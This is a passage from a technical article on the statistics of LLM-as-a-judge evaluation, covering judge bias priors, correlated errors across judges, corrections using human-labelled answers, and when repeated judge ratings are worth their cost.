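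A simpler version of this idea shows the effect in the running example, where A scores 0.25 higher than B. Suppose the judge's biases towards the two candidates have independent priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. This adds 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 to the variance of the gap. The probability that A is better is then 0.77 with one rating per answer and 0.79 with unlimited ratings, compared with 0.93 and 0.96 without the bias terms.

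Vossler and colleagues compared their 95% rank intervals with ordinary bootstrap intervals on five benchmarks. The table shows the share of candidates whose true rank was inside the interval.

| Benchmark | Bootstrap | With priors on judge quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 56% | 89% |
| MMLU Pro | 47% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH | 37% | 74% |
| SummEval (summaries) | 73% | 92% |
| MT-Bench | 100% | 100% |

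Wider intervals always contain more true ranks, so better coverage alone doesn't prove that a model describes its judges well. The rankings themselves changed little. Their correlation with the true ranking rose from 0.88 to 0.94 on MMLU Pro and fell slightly on GPQA, from 0.922 to 0.916. On Omni-MATH, coverage was still far below 95%, and the "true" ranking came from language models that had seen reference solutions.

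The results also depend on the form of the prior. The prior that worked rules out a judge that systematically gives better answers lower ratings. An alternative without this restriction produced a partly reversed ranking on GPQA, whose correlation with the true ranking was −0.56.

### Several judges and several wordings

Changing the judge or the wording can reveal part of the bias that replicas hide. Write the bias towards candidate m, under judge j and wording w, as

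β_m + δ_mj + ω_mw

The term δ_mj is specific to one judge and ω_mw to one wording. If these terms are independent, averaging over J judges and W wordings divides the variance of δ_mj by J and that of ω_mw by W. As the studies of variance components showed, adding a judge often reduces the total error more than adding replicas does. But neither this averaging nor adding replicas reduces β_m, the bias that all the judges and wordings share.

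*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* suggests that judges share a large part of their error. Nine judges from seven model families labelled the logical relation between the sentences in each pair. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the design-effect formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 (1/0.39) independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

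The panel was hardly more accurate than its best member on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and clearly less accurate on another (77.7% against 84.2%). People often disagree on these difficult items, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 annotators, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may be defensible readings. A smaller set of comparisons between answers gave a similar figure of two effective votes.

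Agreement among judges is weak evidence that a ranking is unbiased, because all of them may overrate the same candidate. If the ranking changes with the judge, the evaluator knows that at least one judge is biased.

### Human-labelled answers in the same model

To estimate a bias that all judges share, the evaluator needs ratings from outside the panel. In the latent model, people can enter as additional raters of a random sample of each candidate's answers:

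human rating = μ_h + θ_m − b_i + u_mi + human noise

judge rating = μ_j + θ_m − b_i + u_mi + β_mj + v_mij + e_mijk

β_mj is judge j's total bias towards candidate m, and v_mij is the judge's stable error on a single answer. The human ratings are the reference, so they have no bias term. The average difference between judge and human ratings on the labelled answers, after allowing for severity, estimates β_mj. Ranks computed from the posterior include the uncertainty in that estimate. If a candidate has no human labels, the judge's bias towards it remains as uncertain as it was under the prior.

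#### Why a shared correction is not enough

Many correction methods estimate the judge's errors once and apply the same correction to every candidate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula from medical testing:

corrected accuracy = (acceptance rate − b) / (a − b)

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, an acceptance rate of 65% becomes (0.65 − 0.3)/0.5 = 70%, which is the true value in the example above. But the rival with persuasive wrong answers had an acceptance rate of 68%, which the formula converts to 76% instead of the true 60%. The shared correction divides every gap by a − b, so it can enlarge a gap that favors the wrong model but can't reverse it.

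In Fiedler's biology comparison, a shared correction also increased Gemma 3's false deficit, from 12.7 to 33.0 points under one judge and from 11.5 to 21.8 under the other. With separate human-labelled answers for each model, prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. This method starts from the average human rating and uses the judge's ratings to make that estimate less uncertain. It gives the judge little weight if the judge tracks the human ratings poorly. Fiedler recommends comparing a − b between candidates before sharing any correction.

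*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) fits a straight line from judge scores to reference scores, using a Bayesian model that shares information between scoring criteria. A slope close to zero is a sign that the judge's scores barely change with quality. In a test with 1,500 labelled answers, scores corrected with the line still differed from the reference scores by 0.359 points on average, compared with 0.320 for a flexible curve, because the judge's distortion wasn't linear. The test used a simulated judge, and GPT-4 scores in place of human ones. Like the shared formula, a single line with a positive slope can't correct a ranking, because it leaves the order of the average scores unchanged.

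#### How many labels, and whose

Correcting a judge's constant offset takes few human labels. In the audit of essay marking, correcting each judge's average severity with 10 human-marked essays lowered the typical error from 191 to 167 points, and using 100 essays lowered it only to 160. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about particular essays.

Correcting biases that differ by candidate takes more labels, because each candidate requires its own sample. Vossler and colleagues tried prediction-powered inference with human-quality labels for 5% of the questions. The resulting rank intervals contained 89% to 95% of the true ranks on three benchmarks. But so few labels leave a lot of sampling error, and on GPQA the method's ranking had a correlation of only 0.77 with the true one, compared with 0.92 for their model without labels.

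Human ratings also have limits as a reference. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that people can reasonably disagree, for example about whether a comment is toxic, and that reducing their ratings to one label hides this disagreement. In an experiment with five commercial models as judges, the judge that agreed best with such labels performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by taking the disagreement into account. An analyst can preserve the disagreement by entering each person's rating separately, as with the judge's replicas. However, if the raters favour long answers, the model's estimates of quality will favour them too.

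### The case for replicas

Defenders of replication can reply that it was meant only to measure noise. The audit of essay marking used T = 0.7 partly to make the variance among replicas measurable.

Replicas also make the bias easier to estimate. With L labelled answers for a candidate, the variance of the estimated bias is

(s_v² + s_h² + s_e²/K)/L

where s_v² is the variance of the judge's stable misreadings and s_h² that of human noise. Suppose all three variances are 0.5 and people have rated 50 answers. One judge rating per answer gives a standard error of 0.173, and five give 0.148. Reaching 0.148 with single ratings would take 68 human labels. The 200 extra judge calls therefore save 18 human ratings, which is worthwhile if a human rating costs more than about 11 calls. Even unlimited replicas would save only 25 human ratings, because they leave s_v² and s_h² unchanged.
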